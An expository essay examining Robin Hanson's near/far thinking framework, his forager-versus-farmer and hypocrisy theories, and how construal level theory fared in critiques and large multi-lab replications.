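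But anthropologists report that nomadic forager bands share food, make decisions together and rarely tolerate open dominance. These bands punish men who brag or give orders by avoiding them, exiling them or even killing them. If nobody can use allies to take the food or the women, cunning should be much less useful. Foragers needed some extra brainpower for language, but after that their brains could have shrunk.

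Hanson answered that rules expressed in words have unclear boundaries. A hunter who wants to keep the best part of a kill might find something the sharing rule doesn't cover, or give away just enough to comply. He might persuade a witness not to tell, argue that what he did counts as sharing, or arrange for his friends to agree that it does. All of these tactics require intelligence. Most norms also forbid deliberate evasion, so the hunter benefits from sincerely believing he is generous.

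As evidence, Hanson pointed out that people seem to like vague rules. Foragers often forbid many more marriages than they need to for genetic reasons, and they punish sorcery without concrete proof. Robin Dunbar, known for the theory that social life drove the growth of primate brains, told Hanson that the idea was close to his own view. But rules could be vague simply because nobody can list every case in advance. Hanson also gave no evidence that sly foragers ended up with more food or children than honest ones.

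Some hypocrisy may be accidental. One reader noted that anybody who believes in both telling the truth and helping others will sometimes have to break one rule to keep the other. He suggested looking at what people do once they notice the inconsistency. Someone who is embarrassed and revises the rule was probably just inconsistent, while someone who makes excuses and carries on may have a mind that works to preserve the hypocrisy.

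Hanson connected *Homo Hypocritus*, which doesn't mention near and far, to the two modes in *Far is Hypocritical*, where he called the ability to switch modes "an important enabler" of this kind of hypocrisy. The hunter can praise sharing in far mode, then keep the meat in near mode. Hanson also believed that much of charity, school and medicine serves to show off abilities and loyalties, and in *Homo Hypocritus Signals* he used the same theory to explain why people are so unaware of this. If forager bands punished open bragging and scheming, their descendants would have learned to do both without knowing it.

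### Foragers, farmers and far ideals

In several posts from October 2010, reprinted in *Our Past*, Hanson argued that many political disputes are between forager and farmer ways of life. Foragers share, travel, talk things over and are relaxed about sex. Farmers work harder and care more about order, religion, hierarchy and self-control. He thought that fear helped to enforce the unnatural behaviour farming required, and that people drift back to forager ways as they become rich and less afraid.

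The posts of 4, 6 and 7 October that set out this theory don't use the terms near and far, and the division between foragers and farmers doesn't match the one between near and far. Hanson had assigned self-control, polite speech and obedience to authority to farmers, but the list he published later that month puts the first two under far and obedience under near. It also puts trust, which he had assigned to foragers, under far.

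Hanson connected foragers to far thinking most closely in *Beware Commitment*. Foragers had few ways to hold one another to promises, so their far minds "could usually wax idealistic without much concern for expensive consequences". Farmers could enforce promises better, but they took care to enforce only a limited set. This explains why foragers could hold ideals with little consequence. It doesn't imply that they thought more abstractly than farmers, or that forager values in general are far.

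Hanson thought people still prefer ideals that demand little of them. They praise living up to their ideals but avoid contracts that would force them to, even to lose weight. He was therefore wary of Yudkowsky's hope of giving a very powerful AI a permanent summary of human ideals, because he thought this would let far thinking permanently override near thinking. Michael Vassar objected that Yudkowsky knew the danger of fixed commandments. Yudkowsky had proposed that the AI do what people would choose if they "knew more, thought faster" and were more the people they wished to be. Hanson replied that any real version would need many further details, and that he expected far attitudes to influence them.

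His other remarks on history are hard to reconcile with this. In *Near-Far Summary*, he wrote that far minds provide the self-control that civilisations need, and that civilised people became more hypocritical "by becoming more far". If so, farmers should be more far than foragers, and rich people who return to forager ways should become less far. *Dark Is Far* does describe people as "more near in the rich modern world", but it attributes this to electric light, because experiments had found that people think more abstractly in the dark.

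These claims fit together only if "far" has two meanings. Civilisation may have made people plan further ahead, while foragers could talk idealistically at less risk. Hanson didn't make this distinction in those posts. He tied foragers to far ideals more directly in 2017, in another post in *Our Past*. There he wrote that members of a safe band tried to look good by "far-view idealistic and empathy-based norms".

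In *Staying Like Foragers* (2026), Hanson combined the two ideas. He argued that modern elites talk like foragers around a campfire, but that education has made their talk more abstract and they treat the whole world as their band. To test whether modern values are a return to forager values, he asked three language models to list 100 Western cultural changes in each of four periods and classify them. Of the changes they could classify, 89 percent moved towards forager ways in the last century, 59 and 65 percent in the two centuries before, and 37 percent between 1400 and 1726. The models both chose and classified the changes, and the test did not cover abstract thinking.

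### Later uses

In 2012, Hanson warned that in far choices, such as those about public policy, people give basic values too much weight compared with practical constraints. Readers answered that near choices are often bad too, as when people skip the gym or drive home drunk. In an August 2022 post in *Our Thinking*, he used far mode to explain the sacred. He suggested that groups view sacred things abstractly even from close up, so that all members see them the same way. For instance, he thought Americans treat medicine as sacred, and so trust doctors without checking their track records. That October he applied the idea to love, which most people have experienced many times but still find hard to describe or weigh against other things.

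## How well has the framework stood up to critics and new experiments?

Hanson's readers quickly picked up the words near and far, and often used them more loosely than he did. The LessWrong wiki copied his lists and described near and far as "two modes (or a spectrum of modes)" of thinking. According to the entry, people choose a mode by how distant something is or by how much detail they need. These two criteria can conflict, since an engineer may need every detail of a bridge that nobody will build for ten years.

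In an early application of the framework, *Far & Near / Runaway Trolleys / The Proximity Of (Fat) Strangers* (botogol, 2010) took up the trolley problem, in which a runaway trolley will kill five people unless somebody sacrifices one. botogol classed pulling a lever as far and shoving a fat stranger off a bridge as near, which would explain why most people will pull the lever but won't shove the man. At a lecture on the puzzle, botogol, who had always favoured pushing, sat beside a fat man who looked just like the one in the lecturer's cartoon and was too embarrassed to vote for it. botogol concluded that the bridge story was also far, and that only a real stranger is near.

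Other readers explained the refusal to push without using either mode. One thought people can't believe that a man's body would stop a trolley. Another, SilasBarta, argued that workers on a track have accepted the risk of trolleys, but a bystander on a bridge hasn't accepted the risk of being thrown off. A different reader recommended the *Saw* horror films as practice in near thinking, although by Hanson's account a film supplies only detached detail.

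### Objections to its breadth

A reader called Psychohistorian noticed that botogol had first called the push near, then far once the verdict changed. If people can decide which mode was at work after they see the judgment, the framework will fit any judgment. Hanson asked whether Psychohistorian would really call a concept from "dozens of academic papers" meaningless because it was hard to apply in one context. Psychohistorian replied that a major limitation doesn't make an idea meaningless, and that phrenology and Freud had plenty of papers behind them too. The objection was that hardly anyone first worked out what near and far thinking would each suggest about a problem, then checked what people actually thought. Hanson didn't answer this in the thread.

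This is a good objection to Hanson's list in particular. The bridge case is near because shoving a man is concrete, but far because it is hypothetical and very unlikely. With so many traits on each side, most situations will have some of both, and Hanson gave no rule for weighing them.

In *Distance from a distance* (2019), the economist Stefan Trautmann made a similar complaint about construal level theory itself. He pointed out that the theory doesn't specify how much distance counts as large, so a researcher who finds no effect can always say that the distance was too small. Likelihood is even harder to classify, because a 10 percent chance of winning a prize is also a 90 percent chance of not winning it. Similarly, a small chance that cryonics will work is a large chance that it won't, and it isn't clear which should determine the mode. Social distance has several dimensions, and Trautmann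 asked whether a good friend one meets once a year is closer than a colleague one sees almost every day.

SilasBarta complained that the wiki lists grouped terms with only "some vague relationship to each other". The four distances do seem somewhat related. Trautmann cites two studies by Klaus Fiedler and colleagues in which people's perceptions of them were positively correlated. Distance and abstraction are harder to treat as one thing. According to *Shifting narrative perspective and construal level shape emotional response*, Williams, Stein and Galguera varied both at once and found that they had distinct and sometimes contradictory effects on people's feelings.

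Trautmann also tried to repeat experiments in which one distance made a further distance seem smaller. That effect counted against Hanson's claim to Yudkowsky that far bias doesn't saturate. In one of the original experiments, students in New York guessed that a seven-mile taxi ride would cost about $27 in New York and $21 in Los Angeles, supposedly because the ride felt shorter in a remote city. In two experiments by Trautmann, with 239 people altogether, students in the Dutch city of Tilburg guessed slightly higher fares for a ride in distant Groningen than for one of the same length in Tilburg, though the differences could easily be due to chance. Trautmann's other attempts to repeat the effect also failed. The evidence against Hanson's claim is therefore weaker than it seemed, though there is still no evidence for it.

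Another reader agreed that evolution had favoured display, but thought Hanson overstated the virtues of near thinking and overlooked those of far thinking. Even if people first valued truth for show, they can use the ideal to make themselves care more about truth. Hanson's posts are also far thoughts, so anyone who believes that far thoughts don't aim at truth has a reason to distrust the posts. Hanson's best defence is his own 2008 rule that people should test abstractions on familiar cases before applying them to distant ones.

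His list does imply at least one prediction that could fail such a test. "Then" and "abstract" are both far traits, so people who imagine doing something next year should describe it more abstractly than people who imagine doing it tomorrow. People should also describe an action more abstractly if it happens in another city, probably won't happen, or is done by somebody unlike them.

### The questionnaire and the original experiments

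Psychologists usually test this with the Behavior Identification Form, the questionnaire of "how" and "why" descriptions. The full version covers 25 everyday actions, such as brushing one's teeth, and the score is the number of "why" answers.

Psychologists compare experiments using an effect size called d. It is the difference between two groups' average scores divided by the standard deviation, which measures how much individual scores vary. If scores follow a bell curve and d is 0.92, the average person in the higher group scores above about 82 percent of the lower group, compared with 50 percent if d is zero.

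Liberman and Trope's 1998 experiment, which used 19 of the 25 actions, had an effect of 0.92. But only 32 people took part, and the 95 percent confidence interval, roughly the range of effects that fit the data, ran from 0.18 to 1.66. In 2006, Fujita and colleagues asked 68 students in New York to imagine moving to an apartment either about three miles away or near Los Angeles, and then describe 13 activities there. Students who imagined Los Angeles gave more "why" answers, with an effect of 0.55 and an interval from 0.06 to 1.03. Both experiments were influential, and either could have greatly overestimated the effect.

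### The multi-lab replication

Calderon and colleagues repeated both experiments on a much larger scale in a study published in *Advances in Methods and Practices in Psychological Science* in April 2026. Seventy-eight laboratories tested 11,775 people in 27 countries and regions, nearly 3,000 for each kind of distance. The researchers wrote and registered the code for their main analyses before collecting any data.

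The researchers found no suitable experiments to repeat for likelihood and social distance, so they designed new ones around the same questionnaire. For likelihood, participants imagined helping a friend who had either a 95 or a 5 percent chance of getting a job and would move only if he or she got it. For social distance, the researchers tailored an imaginary person to each participant. A 24-year-old British woman might imagine the actions of Hannah, who was 26 and had a lot in common with her, or Paul, who was 44 and had little in common with her.

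A positive effect in the table means more abstract answers in the distant condition, as the theory predicts:

| Distance | Original effect (d) | New effect (d) | 95 percent interval | Change in abstract answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time | 0.92 | 0.08 | 0.003 to 0.16 | 0.32 more out of 19 |
| Space | 0.55 | 0.04 | −0.03 to 0.11 | 0.11 more out of 13 |
| Likelihood | (new design) | 0.03 | −0.05 to 0.11 | 0.06 more out of 9 |
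| Social distance | (new design) | −0.27 | −0.34 to −0.19 | 1.39 fewer out of 25 |

Moving an action from tomorrow to next year raised the average number of abstract answers only slightly, from 9.09 to 9.41. The average person who imagined next year chose more abstract answers than about 53 percent of those who imagined tomorrow. Five of the 19 actions showed a clear difference in the predicted direction, and five showed a clear difference in the opposite direction.

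The result for social distance, which looks like a refutation, comes from a flaw in the questionnaire. "Why" answers tend to sound nicer than "how" answers, as a reviewer pointed out before the study began. People choose nicer descriptions for someone like themselves, so they gave Hannah more "why" answers than Paul. When Calderon and colleagues controlled for how positive the answers sounded, the effect of social distance fell to 0.006. The same correction raised the effect of time slightly, to 0.12, so optimism about next year doesn't seem to explain that effect.

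The questionnaire can detect a change in abstraction. In preliminary tests, directly asking people to imagine events in abstract or concrete terms changed their scores by 1.42 standard deviations. The researchers tested four other measures the same way, and none worked as intended on a computer. That left the questionnaire, which covers only the difference between why and how. It doesn't show whether people also sort things into broader groups when an event is distant, as the students did with the tents and marshmallows.

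### Other replications and publication bias

Other experiments have supported the theory no better than the questionnaire did. *Empirical Audit of Construal Level Theory* (2025), presented at a meeting of the Society for the Improvement of Psychological Science (SIPS), describes repeats of 20 published studies, with samples two and a half times as large as the originals and 6,513 people in total. Nineteen of the 20 failed to replicate. The average correlation was below 0.10, or a d of about 0.2. Because the researchers chose the studies at random, critics can't easily say that they picked the weakest ones.

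Earlier reviews had been much more favourable. In 2015, Soderberg and colleagues combined more than a hundred experiments and found that distance had a medium-sized effect on abstraction, about 0.5 for distance in time. But averaging published experiments overstates the effect if researchers publish their successes and not their failures. Maier and colleagues reanalysed the same data in 2024 with a method that corrects for this, and Calderon and colleagues report that the corrected effect was close to zero. Published experiments also succeeded far more often than experiments of their size should have. The median experiment had 70 participants, but an 80 percent chance of detecting an effect as small as 0.08 requires 4,927.

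Statistical corrections of this kind aren't reliable enough to settle the matter. *Forecasting Replication Study Results from Meta-Analyses* (2026) describes a comparison of 15 psychology topics in which combined estimates from published work averaged nearly three times the effects found in multi-lab replications. Three standard corrections barely narrowed the gap. For construal level theory and time, the gap is about sixfold, so the literature looks unusually inflated even for psychology.

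Before the multi-lab project began to collect data, the psychologist Ulrich Schimmack predicted in Replication Index's *Construal Level Theory is Bullshit* (2022) that it would find an effect below 0.2, and it did. Psychohistorian had wanted users of near and far to make this kind of advance prediction. Schimmack also examined 3,970 test results from 200 articles and estimated that only 14 percent of all the tests researchers had run, including unpublished ones, would have been statistically significant. That estimate is rough because his sample mixed tests of the theory with tests of other things.

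Hanson relied on experiments on moral judgment to argue that far thinking makes people hypocritical. In 2008, Eyal, Liberman and Trope reported that people judge distant wrongs more harshly and distant good deeds more favourably. Gong and Medin tried to repeat this in 2012 and got the opposite result. In *Replication of Experiments Evaluating Impact of Psychological Distance on Moral Judgment*, Žeželj and Jokić then ran four larger studies. Distance in time had no systematic effect, but social distance had the effect that Eyal and colleagues reported. People may therefore judge a stranger's tax evasion more harshly than a friend's, but there is little reason to expect them to judge tax evasion more harshly if it will happen next year rather than tomorrow.

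### The defence of the theory

The theory's defenders replied to the multi-lab study in the same journal with *The Effect of Psychological Distance on Level of Construal*, which lists several faults in the study. Many participants weren't paying attention, some weren't native speakers of the language they were reading, and some translations changed the meaning of the materials. The defenders also thought the descriptions of distance were confusing, weak or mixed up with how pleasant things sounded. They reanalysed some of the data and ran a new study, and found an effect of time in both.

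The complaint about attention has some basis. In the time experiment, 21.5 percent of participants couldn't correctly say afterwards when they had imagined the actions taking place. When Calderon and colleagues excluded them, the effect was still 0.08, but the interval now just included zero. They also found no evidence that the effect differed between countries or languages, which is hard to explain if bad translations had hidden a large effect. Participants who read the questionnaire in a second language could still have been a problem, since every country may have had some.

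The dispute about weak descriptions is harder to resolve. Participants rated next year as much more distant than tomorrow, by about one standard deviation, and the other three contrasts were even stronger. The defenders object that these ratings didn't test the manipulations themselves, because each participant rated a description from an experiment they hadn't taken part in. The ratings show that people recognise next year as distant, but not that participants felt the distance while choosing answers about their teeth. Trautmann had asked in 2019 for a check that both sides would accept in advance. Without one, the theory's supporters can explain away a failure by saying that participants didn't feel the distance.

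The best evidence for a stronger method comes from an earlier experiment. In *Does temporal distance influence abstraction?*, Sánchez, Coleman and Ledgerwood had students at the University of California, Davis, select the date one day or one year ahead and spend a minute imagining their lives then. They excluded students who got the date wrong or failed other checks, which left 485. Students who imagined the following year chose an average of 13.88 abstract answers out of 25, compared with 12.60 for those who imagined the next day. The effect size was 0.276, and the researchers had preregistered their analysis.

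Spending an extra minute imagining may well make distance matter more. The effect could still be small, because the experiment's interval started at 0.097, within the range that the multi-lab study found. Sánchez and colleagues also list an unpublished 2009 study by Bar-Anan of 897 people, in which those who imagined the distant future gave *fewer* abstract answers (d = −0.18). Together, these results make a small effect of time plausible, perhaps a larger one when people concentrate on the date. They don't support the strong effect reported in 1998, or comparable effects for the other three distances.

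Another commentary, *Rethinking the Evaluation of Psychological Theories*, also questions the replication's design and measurement, but proposes that psychologists stop asking whether a theory has succeeded or failed and instead keep better shared records of how its claims change. That would help with construal level theory, whose supporters have never agreed on what result would count against it. Hanson doesn't seem to have responded to the replications of 2025 and 2026.

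### Which of Hanson's claims depend on the theory

Hanson's argument about the future depends most directly on the theory. He thought that distance itself makes people picture things in a coarse, orderly way, even when they know the details. If a year's delay barely changes how people describe brushing their teeth, far mode probably isn't the main reason their picture of the year 2200 has so little detail. They may just know very little about 2200. Looking into a cryonics company's finances would still help a forecaster, but by reducing ignorance rather than by correcting for far mode. His explanation of disagreement, in which people see their own reasons in detail and other people's from afar, has the same weakness.

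Hanson's claims about idealism require only that distance affects people's choices, whether or not it makes them think more abstractly. People may support a worthy programme more readily when it starts in two years because it requires nothing of them today. The multi-lab study didn't test effects like this one, but Calderon and colleagues asked how such a small effect on abstraction could produce the large effects on behaviour that earlier experiments had reported. Something else may produce those effects, or many of them may not be real either.

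The claim that opinions about remote matters have little consequence for the people who hold them doesn't depend on construal level theory. It applies to what the manager with the foreign engineers says about immigration at dinner, whether she thinks about the subject in general terms or in detail. Hanson's theory that vague norms reward clever evasion and his rule about testing ideas on familiar cases don't depend on construal level theory either. He does need it for his further claim that the mind uses sparse thinking for display and detailed thinking for decisions, with distance as the cue.

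An experimenter could separate these ideas by asking people about a distant policy, giving everyone the same details, and making some of them pay if their answer is wrong. If people drift towards opinions that look good because they lose little by being wrong, those with money at stake should give less flattering answers, even though the policy is just as distant for them.
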